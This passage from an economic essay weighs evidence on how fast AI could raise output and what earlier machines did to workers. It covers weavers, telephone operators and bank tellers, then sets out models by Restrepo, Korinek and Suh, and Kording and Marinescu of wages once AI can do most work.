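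Some industries may be further along. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Soto and colleagues found that productivity also grew faster than elsewhere in a broader group of industries with high exposure to AI, including finance and professional services. But the trends have been fairly steady over time, which suggests that much of the lead is not due to AI. Even if an industry with 5 percent of output raised its productivity growth by 5 percentage points, national productivity growth would rise by only a quarter of a point.

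The gap between capability and output is strong evidence against the idea that growth follows capability within months. It also counts against the fastest forecasts, such as GATE's for 2027. But it is much weaker evidence about the next decade, because fast and slow adoption look alike at first.

The S-curves from the first table show how alike slow and fast adoption look early on. Korinek and colleagues estimated that firms used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If adoption is now 1.4 percent complete and AI will eventually raise output by 50 percent, it would have raised output by about 0.7 percent so far on either the 30-year curve or the 5-year one. Over the past year, it would have added 0.1 percentage points to growth on the slow curve and 0.4 on the fast one, a difference too small to see in the productivity figures.

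Data on use can't settle the matter yet either. The 1.4 percent is a rough guess that falls within the range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours for 2024, so it is hard to say how quickly use has grown. But the two curves would soon separate. AI would keep adding about 0.1 points a year on the slow curve, while on the fast one it would add 0.9 points in the next year, 2.1 in the year after and 4.3 in the third, which would be hard to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

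## What happened to workers when machines arrived

How fast firms adopt a technology also matters to workers, because they need time to find other work. Optimists about AI often point out that two centuries of machines caused no lasting mass unemployment, while pessimists point to the weavers whom machines drove into poverty. Both are right, because machines can affect total employment, wages and displaced workers in different ways. Employment can grow while wages fall, and a labour market can recover even if the displaced workers never do.

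### The handloom weavers

Machinery both helped and hurt British cotton workers within about 50 years. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795. Spinners rioted against the machines in 1779, but the protests soon died down. People still wove cloth by hand at home, and plentiful, cheap yarn created far more work for weavers, including many former spinners.

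The economic historian Robert Allen describes the result of progress in spinning as a golden age for weavers. In Allen (2017), *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, their number grows from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to building labourers' pay. Spinning and weaving are complementary tasks, and weavers gained from progress in spinning because people still did the weaving.

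High pay also gave manufacturers more reason to replace the weavers. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1802, passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. Allen calculates that, with weavers so expensive, the machine broke even at 33 passes a minute. At the weavers' old relative wage, it would have needed about 70, a speed inventors took nearly two more decades to reach. Ireland provides some support for this argument. Linen manufacturers there kept using handlooms in the 1840s, when labour was very cheap, and began switching to power looms after the Famine, when wages rose.

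Weavers' pay then collapsed, as the wage data Acemoglu and Johnson use show. The wages are in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average weekly pay in the industry | 201 pence | 108 pence |

Employment in cotton rose by a third over these 14 years while average pay fell by almost half. Anyone looking only at the number of jobs would have seen a thriving industry. Weavers' real wages (what their pay could buy) fell by more than half.

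The power loom was probably only part of the reason for the fall in weavers' pay up to 1820. Britain had about 14,000 power looms that year. Even though each was roughly as fast as a good weaver and ran for longer hours, together they probably made less than a tenth of the cloth. The trade was easy to learn, and the growing number of weavers must have pushed down pay as well. The machine had a larger effect later. Power looms wove 5 percent of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95 percent by about 1845. By 1830 weavers' weekly pay was down to 75 pence, the same as in 1770, although prices had risen since. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

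Handloom weavers had few other jobs to move to. Britain had about 11,000 factory weaving jobs in 1820, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline enough to accept lower earnings at home. Hundreds of thousands kept weaving by hand, working longer hours for less money.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress influenced him. This is plausible, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty, but nobody has found direct evidence.

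### Engels' pause and the dispute over wages

Weavers were a small part of the British workforce, so their experience doesn't show what happened to wages in general. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 about the poverty of English workers.

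Allen explains the pause with a version of the Solow model in which people save only out of income from property. New inventions needed factories, cities and machines, so they raised the return on capital, from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent in the middle of the 19th. Profits took a growing share of income, and the owners of capital invested part of them. In his account, this investment took decades to give each worker much more capital. Once it had caught up, around the middle of the century, wages grew along with productivity.

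In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes the size of the pause in real wage growth. He lowers the estimated rise in output per worker from 46 to 39 percent. Estimates of the rise in real wages vary much more, depending on which historian's data one uses.

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
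| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show hardly any gap between wages and output over the whole period. Much of the disagreement is about the cost of living. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but argues that Clark's other changes made the index worse, and adds that even Clark's wage series has a pause in it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher wage series and keeps Allen's.

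He still reaches a different conclusion about who gained, because he uses a different measure of prices to calculate labour's share of income. Suppose money wages stay the same, the price of cloth halves and the price of food doesn't change. A worker who spends most of his wages on food is hardly better off. But the mill owner must now sell twice as much cloth to pay for an hour of the worker's labour, so the owner is not keeping a larger share of what the mill produces. British workers were in a similar position, since manufactured goods became much cheaper and food did not.

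Between 1780 and 1840, wages rose by about 44 percent relative to the prices of what Britain produced, slightly more than output per worker did. Crafts therefore finds that labour's share of income rose from 57 to 59 percent, whereas Allen finds that it fell from 55 to 49 percent. Profits took a growing share, but in Crafts's figures the increase came at the expense of landowners.

The evidence that living standards grew slowly, at least until the 1820s, is much stronger than the evidence that machines moved income from workers to the owners of capital. Machines may not even be the main reason wages grew slowly. Britain's population was growing three times as fast as before 1770, and Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such an increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers even in 1851, so most people had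 jobs that the new machines had barely changed.

### Farming

Mechanised farming eventually displaced far more people than the power loom, but more slowly. About 36 percent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801. The share then fell while other industries grew, and Acemoglu and Johnson report no mass unemployment. In the United States, about 40 percent of workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Tractors, which replaced horses as well as people, were one reason for the decline. Another was that people spent a shrinking share of their money on food, so the economy could grow without needing many more farmers.

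The American decline in farming averages about 2.5 percent a year. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so farming could have shrunk at this average pace without anyone losing a job, as long as farmers' children chose other work. However, the decline was faster in the middle of the 20th century, and many people had to leave. The number of British handloom weavers fell by about 10 percent a year between 1834 and 1850, four times as fast as retirement alone would allow.

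Slow change over a century can also include sudden losses. Threshing, which separates grain from straw, had given English farm labourers work in winter. Threshing machines took away those earnings, and labourers rioted across the countryside from 1830 to 1832 in the Captain Swing riots. Crafts cites research by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, who attribute the unrest to the spread of the machines. The city jobs that the labourers' grandchildren would find did little to help those who lost their winter income in 1830.

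### Telephone operators

Historians can rarely say what became of the individual workers a machine replaced. American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, are an exception. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next 20 years, the telephone company AT&T equipped exchanges serving over half of its network to let customers dial calls themselves.

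AT&T converted to dial telephones one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to compare nearly 3,000 cities. They found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched. The drop eliminated about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired. Since operators usually stayed only a few years, the switch may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of some age groups.

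To follow the existing operators, the two economists linked census records ten years apart, using family trees to find women who had changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. A decade later, the operators were normally 25 percentage points more likely than those women to be telephone operators. In cities that had switched to dialling, the gap was 8 or 9 points smaller. For operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, the gap was normally 40 points, and it was 12 to 14 points smaller in cities that had switched. The displaced women were also less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

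A government survey from 1933 covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 were working elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories, and 27 were not working. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and were earning less than before.

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not previously employed any. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that local wages fell, although wage data for the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression.

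This is some of the best evidence that a local economy can absorb a sudden loss of jobs within about a decade. But the machines took over only one occupation, and offices were hiring more women at the time. The results are weak evidence of what would have happened if secretaries, typists and restaurant workers had been losing their jobs too.

### Bank tellers

In an earlier version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross contrasted the operators' losses with a more optimistic account by the economist James Bessen. His best-known example is the cash machine. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of them, yet the number of bank tellers did not fall for decades. By Bessen's figures, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities. Together, these changes imply that the number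 of urban tellers fell by only about 7 percent. It would have fallen by 35 percent if the number of branches had stayed the same.

Machines also took over most of the routine handling of cash, and bank staff spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Congress and the states had relaxed limits on where banks could open branches, so cash machines were only one reason for the additional branches.

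The offset did not last. Fortune (2016) reported that banks had cut the number of tellers as cash machines took on more complex tasks and customers began to use mobile apps. The United States had more than half a million tellers around 2010 and roughly 350,000 by the early 2020s. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but apps gave customers less reason to visit them. People who cite tellers as proof that automation creates jobs are usually describing the period before 2010. As with the weavers, one technology maintained or raised demand for the occupation before another reduced it.

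### How much work is new

Case studies can't show whether new jobs made up for lost ones across a whole economy. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) therefore tracked the job titles in US census records from 1940 to 2018, and found that roughly 60 percent of American workers now have kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

The share of workers in new kinds of work doesn't quite show that technology replaces the jobs it destroys, though people often cite it for that. The United States had about 47 million workers in 1940 and 156 million in 2018. If 40 percent of workers in 2018 were in older kinds of work, that makes about 62 million people, more than the entire workforce of 1940. Older kinds of work had therefore grown as a group, and new ones accounted for most of the growth in jobs. This is good evidence that employers kept finding uses for a much larger workforce, but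 it doesn't show whether a displaced typist got one of the new jobs, or how much it paid.

The type of new work has changed as well. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in a draft of *New Frontiers*, found that until about 1980 new work was mostly in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A factory worker whose job disappeared in 1960 could more easily move into new work that suited his skills than one whose job disappeared in 1990.

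The published study also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that make its output more valuable. Automation reduced demand for workers in an occupation, and the other inventions increased it. The negative effect of automation has grown over the past four decades, but the positive effect of the other inventions has not.

### Displacement and reinstatement

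Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give a framework for adding up the effects of new technology on workers. Displacement occurs when automation moves tasks from workers to machines. Reinstatement is the opposite effect, and occurs when new tasks arise that people do better than machines. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises total income, and people spend some of that income on things that still need labour.

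Workers as a group gain from automation only if total income rises enough to offset their smaller share of it. An automated checkout that is barely cheaper than a cashier still displaces the cashier but adds almost nothing to income. A mediocre machine can therefore leave workers worse off than an excellent one that takes over the same task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects for the United States from changes in the labour share within each industry. The last row of the table is the growth in total pay per head of population, after inflation. Smaller effects account for the rest of that growth.

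| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

In the four decades before 1987, new tasks for workers made up almost exactly for the ones that machines took over. After that, machines took over tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly. Labour demand fell by a net 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over 30 years.

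Slower productivity growth reduced pay growth even more, by 0.86 points a year, compared with 0.34 points from the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement. American workers after 1987 thus suffered more from slow technological progress than from rapid progress. If machines had displaced them just as fast but productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, total pay would have grown by about 2.2 percent a year.

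The method's weakness is that it does not observe tasks directly. When an industry's labour share falls by more than wages and capital costs can explain, the calculation counts the fall as displacement. Some of the fall may have another cause, such as firms moving labour-intensive work abroad or gaining the power to charge higher prices. The figures also do not show why fewer new tasks appeared. In theory the balance should correct itself, because displacement makes labour cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent new uses for it. This may have happened for the young women who would have become telephone operators, but 30 years was not long enough for it to happen across the whole American economy.

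### The kind of machine and the power of workers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this correction is not automatic. In their reading of the Industrial Revolution, workers benefited when machines created new tasks for them and when workers had enough power to claim part of the gains.

Wages depend on what an additional worker would contribute, and automation can reduce this while raising average output per worker. Suppose ten people in a warehouse move 100 crates a day, and the owner installs a conveyor that moves 180 crates a day with two attendants. Output per worker rises from 10 crates to 90. But if a third attendant would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one, however productive the first two are.

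According to Acemoglu and Johnson, British technology became more favourable to workers from about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, and American methods based on standard parts made unskilled workers more productive. Politics also changed. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together while employers agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill. Later in the century, more men gained the vote and unions could negotiate over pay.

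The cotton industry supports the first half of the argument quite well. Spinning machines raised weavers' pay and power looms lowered it, in the same industry and under much the same laws, so the difference lay largely in which task the machine took over. The evidence that workers' power mattered is weaker. Weavers prospered in the 1790s without the vote because their skill was scarce, and Allen's model produces rising wages after 1840 without any political change. Votes, unions, railways and investment all grew in the same decades, and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

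The timing of new tasks is also in doubt. Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850. But Crafts cites Allen's finding that lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, increased from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. New kinds of jobs were therefore appearing while wages stagnated, though few went to handloom weavers.

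### Employment held up better than pay

None of these machines left a large part of a country's workforce permanently without work. This result is strong because it covers two centuries and some very large changes, including the near disappearance of farming as a common occupation. Whether it would hold for machines that could do most kinds of work is a separate question.

Total employment is a poor measure of how workers fared. Most people can't afford to stop working, so when demand for their labour falls, they often take lower pay or a worse job. Employment looked strong both in handloom weaving before 1820 and in the cities that switched to dial telephones.

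The record on wages is mixed. In Allen (2021), *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, output per worker grows in every period of British and American history since 1620, but average real wages do not. They rose from 1620 to 1770 and again from 1840 to the 1970s, and were flat from 1770 to 1840 and after 1970. Flat wages in the recent period are open to the same kind of dispute as Engels' pause, because the result depends on how one measures prices and whether pay includes benefits such as health insurance. There is less dispute that many less educated Americans have lost ground since 1980. The labour share has also fallen by 10 percent since the early 2000s, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*

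Optimists are right that wages eventually rose far above their level before the Industrial Revolution, but people could wait most of their working lives for the increase. A child who started weaving at ten in 1800 would have been about 50 before average wages in Britain were clearly growing, and by then power looms had taken over most of the trade.

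## Whether machines will go on raising the demand for labour

Many economists expect AI to affect workers roughly as earlier machines did. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* describes their view that AI will take over some jobs, but new ones will appear and people will become more productive overall. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, wrote the article because their fields disagree so sharply about what comes next.

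### The argument from the past

The economists' expectation rests on an argument with three premises:

- When machines take over a task, its output gets cheaper and total income rises.
- People spend part of the extra income on the output of other tasks.
- People always keep some valuable tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply.

If all three claims hold, and the remaining tasks can employ enough people, better machines raise the demand for labour. But the first two would also hold in an economy where machines did everything. People would still get richer, and they would spend the money on more machine work. The conclusion therefore depends on the third claim, about the tasks that people keep.

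Two centuries of evidence support that claim only for machines that could do a narrow range of things. When telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators, young women became typists and waitresses, because no machine could type a dictated letter or wait at table. Their experience is weak evidence about the effects of a machine that can learn the next job as quickly as a person can.

Korinek and Suh (2024) explain in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* why the steady appearance of new kinds of job is weaker evidence than it looks that machines will go on raising the demand for labour. They break jobs down into very small mental tasks, such as recalling a fact or judging whether a piece of text is good enough. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it combines small tasks that people have always done. If most new jobs are like this, a machine that can already do the small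 tasks can do those jobs as soon as they appear.

An economist on the web forum LessWrong objects that economists have mistaken a lucky outcome for a law. *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI* asks readers to imagine people with duller tastes, who use higher incomes to buy more plain wheat and ever larger cars of the same simple kind. Machines could satisfy those wants with very little labour, and ordinary workers might have become poor long before AI. In reality, people wanted endless variety, which kept them busy making things for each other. The essay adds that earlier machines extended what workers could do, whereas AI may replace the brain, which only people could supply.

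The thought experiment shows that the outcome depended on tastes, but it gives little reason to expect a change, because people's appetite for variety shows no sign of fading. The limits of machines are more likely to change, because AI companies are trying to remove them.

### Working horses

Horses are the standard example of workers for whom the trend ended. Steam engines replaced horses in driving machinery and railways replaced them in long-distance transport, yet the number of working horses rose during early industrialisation. Long and short journeys were complements, because trains brought far more goods to each station and horses pulled those goods the last few miles. Then lorries, buses and tractors took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and the number of working horses collapsed within a few decades.

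In 1900 there was a century of good evidence that machines create work for horses, but it did not help predict the next 50 years, when machines replaced them. Handloom weavers similarly prospered until a machine could weave.

Horses could still do useful work when vans replaced them. Suppose a horse costs 2 dollars a day to feed and stable, and a van makes the same deliveries for 1 dollar. The owner would still use the horse if it cost 90 cents a day, but that isn't enough to feed and stable it.

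Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, vote, and own the machines. Someone with enough shares could live well on a wage of zero. But ownership and votes protect a person's income, not the demand for their work. Only the ability to learn directly affects that demand, and it helps only as long as people can learn something that machines can't do more cheaply.

### Comparative advantage and the price of machine time

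Economists often reply that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time the machine takes to cook a meal it could write five reports, whereas a person could write only one in the time they take to cook a meal. If machine time is scarce, the machine's owner does better to have it write reports and to buy meals from people.

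The reasoning is correct, but it does not prevent the person's wage from being very low. An hour of the person's cooking saves three minutes of machine time, so nobody will pay more for it than three minutes of machine time costs. If the machine costs 40 dollars an hour, the cook can earn at most 2 dollars an hour. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common version of this argument, which compares people to ants and AI to a human. People might still have something to trade, because even a very capable AI has to give up one use of its time for another, but they should not expect much in return.

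The limit on pay falls as machines get cheaper. Suppose an AI system needs 80 dollars' worth of machine time to do what a person does in an hour. A worker who earns 30 dollars an hour costs less than the system. If the system's cost halves every year, it falls to 40 dollars after one year, 20 after two and 2.50 after five. From the second year on, the worker must accept less than 30 dollars or move to a task that the system can't do.

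The result depends heavily on how fast the price falls. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of computing power halves roughly every two years, and that the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. After five years, the 80 dollars would fall to 14 dollars at the slower rate and 8 cents at the faster one.

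Two things could make this outcome less severe. Machine time has a market price, which can stay high if demand for chips grows faster than supply. And if machines make most goods, those goods get cheaper too, so 2.50 dollars would buy more than it does today. It might not buy more housing, because machines can't make land. Whether people could live on such a wage depends largely on the price of things that stay scarce.

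### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out where this leads in the long run. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that could do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power then grows without limit. Computers in his model can also control machines, so AGI could do physical work too.

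He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, in the sense that output can't keep rising unless more of this work gets done or its price rises without limit. It might include food, energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists as examples.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If people alone did an essential task, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it became profitable to use computing power for it. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because AI is like the large country in Ricardo's theory of trade. A small country may specialise completely, but a large enough partner produces both goods and sets their relative price.

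In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output becomes

Y = a × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that it would take to replace every worker, and a is the output from one unit of computing power. Computers and people now add to each other instead of multiplying each other. In the bakery's production function, another oven made each baker more productive. In this one, another computer adds a to output and does nothing for the worker next to it. Complementarity between machines and workers has ended, even though food and energy are as complementary as ever.

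Total pay is a × H, which stops growing unless the population keeps growing. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). This share is half when machines supply as much computing power as people do and 1 percent when they supply 99 times as much, and it approaches zero as machines supply still more. People who do supplementary work fare no better, because someone would replace them if they earned more than it cost to replace them.

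Restrepo gives no dates, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose that when software as capable as a person first appears, the world has enough chips to run 10 million copies of it, and that the number of chips then doubles every ten months. At that rate, there would be enough chips to run 8 billion copies, one for each person, after about eight years, and 99 for each person some five and a half years later. The software doesn't exist, the chips would need robots for much of the work, and the doubling may not last. Still, once the technology existed, labour's share could fall over years rather than generations.

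The transition could be smooth or rough, depending on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as they can afford to, and total pay rises along the way. If the right software is scarce, each breakthrough automates a whole task at once. Workers whose last task is automated lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable, while those whose tasks can't yet be automated may become very well paid for a time.

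Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn their old wages. He notes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects this problem to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

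The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo's comparison economy has workers but no computing power, and the model includes no other equipment. Today's wages depend partly on the buildings, vehicles and machines that workers use. A real zone without AI would have to pay for that equipment when investors could earn far more elsewhere.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh's model includes this equipment, and in it wages can fall far below today's level. Tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines steadily become able to do harder ones. The outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. If it does, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines can eventually do every task. Otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

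Automation affects pay in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises pay, and it crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers it. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the model's wage is

w = a × u² / ((1 − u)² / k + u²)²

where u is the share of tasks that only people can do, k is capital per worker and a is a general productivity term. Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and with k at 4.6. The table gives pay as a percentage of its starting level, calculated from these values.

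| Share of tasks machines can do | Pay with today's capital | Pay with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 36 |
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
| 95% | 36 | 182 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Pay rises and then collapses in both columns, but with more capital the peak is much higher and comes later. The collapse is complete once machines can do more than k / (1 + k) of all tasks, which is 82 percent at the starting level of capital. Beyond that point the remaining human tasks can't employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and they earn what a machine would earn. Pay is the same in the first and last rows because in both it equals what a worker could produce without equipment.

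Wages therefore depend on a race. Automation pushes the economy down the table, and investment moves it to the right. When some tasks are always too hard for machines, Korinek and Suh derive long-run wage growth from the pace of automation. With their parameters it comes to:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
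| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Above 18% | none, after a collapse |

The 1 percent rate is their "business-as-usual" scenario, which resembles the past century. Jones and Tonetti estimated 1.7 percent for the United States and 4.2 percent for the computer industry. On these numbers, automation could run at several times its historical pace and still be very good for workers. The exact figures deserve little trust, because they assume that a unit of capital can produce half its own value every year. But the general pattern is important, because it implies that faster automation raises wages only up to a point, beyond which they collapse.

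If human work has a maximum difficulty, wages eventually collapse however much is invested. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, the ends of the range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years, falling by nearly two thirds while output grows by 18 percent a year.

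They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard-to-automate tasks. Wages collapse, but investment catches up, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages resume growing. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, stresses that the outcome depends on how hard the tasks are to automate and how fast AI improves. A rise or fall in wages would not prove whether labour will keep its value in the long run.

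Some of the model's extensions are less favourable to workers. If 10 percent of income goes to minerals or other irreplaceable resources, pay peaks after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and people lose their scarcity value after 25. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while automation devalues everyone else's work. However, AI that speeds up research raises a, and therefore the wage of people who compete directly with machines. If a grew by 10 percent annually, pay would recover from its collapse in about 11 years.

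### Physical work as a refuge

In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers displaced by AI can move into physical work. The model divides the economy into "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes classroom teaching and surgery as well as lifting and driving. AI can take over intelligence work, but physical work improves much more slowly. The two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so intelligence work can't fully replace physical work, just as a perfect recipe can't replace the cooking.

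As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical work. Each physical worker becomes more valuable because the thinking that supports the work is better and cheaper. But wages are also pushed down because more people compete for physical jobs and share the same equipment. In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first, then fall as this crowding outweighs the gain in each worker's value. Marinescu has warned that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

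That threshold deserves little confidence. Kording and Marinescu had no direct evidence for two important numbers, the weight of physical work in total output and the weight of capital within physical work. They say they chose both values to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall. When they raise the weight of physical work from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation.

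The peak also depends on the assumption that the amount of AI stays fixed while it takes over more tasks. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, or even every two years, wages don't fall at all. Even with this growth, they fall only if physical and intelligence work can replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1.33. This could happen if online lessons became a good substitute for classrooms. Doubling the physical capital raises the peak.

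The model's more durable contribution is a test of whether automation could be lowering wages. Under its assumptions, that can happen only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises. Kording and Marinescu cite research by Menaka Hampole and colleagues which implies that the share in physical occupations such as food preparation has, if anything, declined, because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly. By this test, automation should still have been raising wages. Physical jobs also protect workers only as long as robots lag behind, which is an assumption about engineering, as the claim about remote work once was.

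### Work that people want from people

Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek relay several suggestions: childcare, sport and the arts, religious services, and overseeing AI itself. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs," with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. This preference for people is the best reason to think that they will always keep some valuable tasks, because a machine can't supply a human performance.

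Restrepo doubts that the preference for human providers would survive a large enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the world's best, has perfect knowledge of the patient and never gets tired, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because the doctor wasn't a person. His examples are persuasive for services that people buy for the result, but less so for a football match or a singer at a friend's wedding, where the person is a large part of what people pay for.

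The history of horses is somewhat encouraging. Trammell and Korinek point out that real spending on horses has risen and fallen since motor vehicles arrived but has not approached zero. People now keep horses mainly for sport and pleasure. But that spending is spread over far fewer horses, and the number of people would not shrink in the same way.

Workers now receive about 60 percent of output. If output grew tenfold, spending only 6 percent of it on human work would keep total pay at today's level. Nobody knows whether people would spend that much, or whether the money would reach ordinary workers rather than a few famous performers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory can't predict the price of services provided by people.

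### Employment and pay in 2026

The clearest sign of harm so far is among people at the start of their careers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI's effect on employment, that uses more data. The revised study found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap for young workers exposed to AI had widened to 19 percent.

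A gap of this kind measures employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. It would be about 19 percent if employment fell by 12 percent in exposed jobs and rose by 9 percent in the others, or if it stayed flat in exposed jobs and rose by 23 percent in the others. The size of the gap matters less than whether today's graduates find other work, as the young women shut out of telephone exchanges did.

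Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used administrative records to follow workers in Denmark as firms adopted chatbots. Kording and Marinescu report that adoption had no effect on employment, and that workers who used the chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes the effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years as small. A tool that saves 3 percent of someone's time could hardly have eliminated many jobs. These results show that early chatbots changed little, but they don't show that more capable systems would complement workers.

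National figures are ambiguous too. US unemployment was still low in late 2026, which counts against the claim that AI has already made large numbers of people unemployable. It is weaker evidence that demand for labour has held up, because people who lose good jobs often take worse ones.

Labour's share of income has moved in the direction Restrepo's model predicts. But the American share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI, and firms still use AI for very little of their work. AI therefore can't have caused most of the decline, though it might accelerate it.

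### Evidence that would settle more

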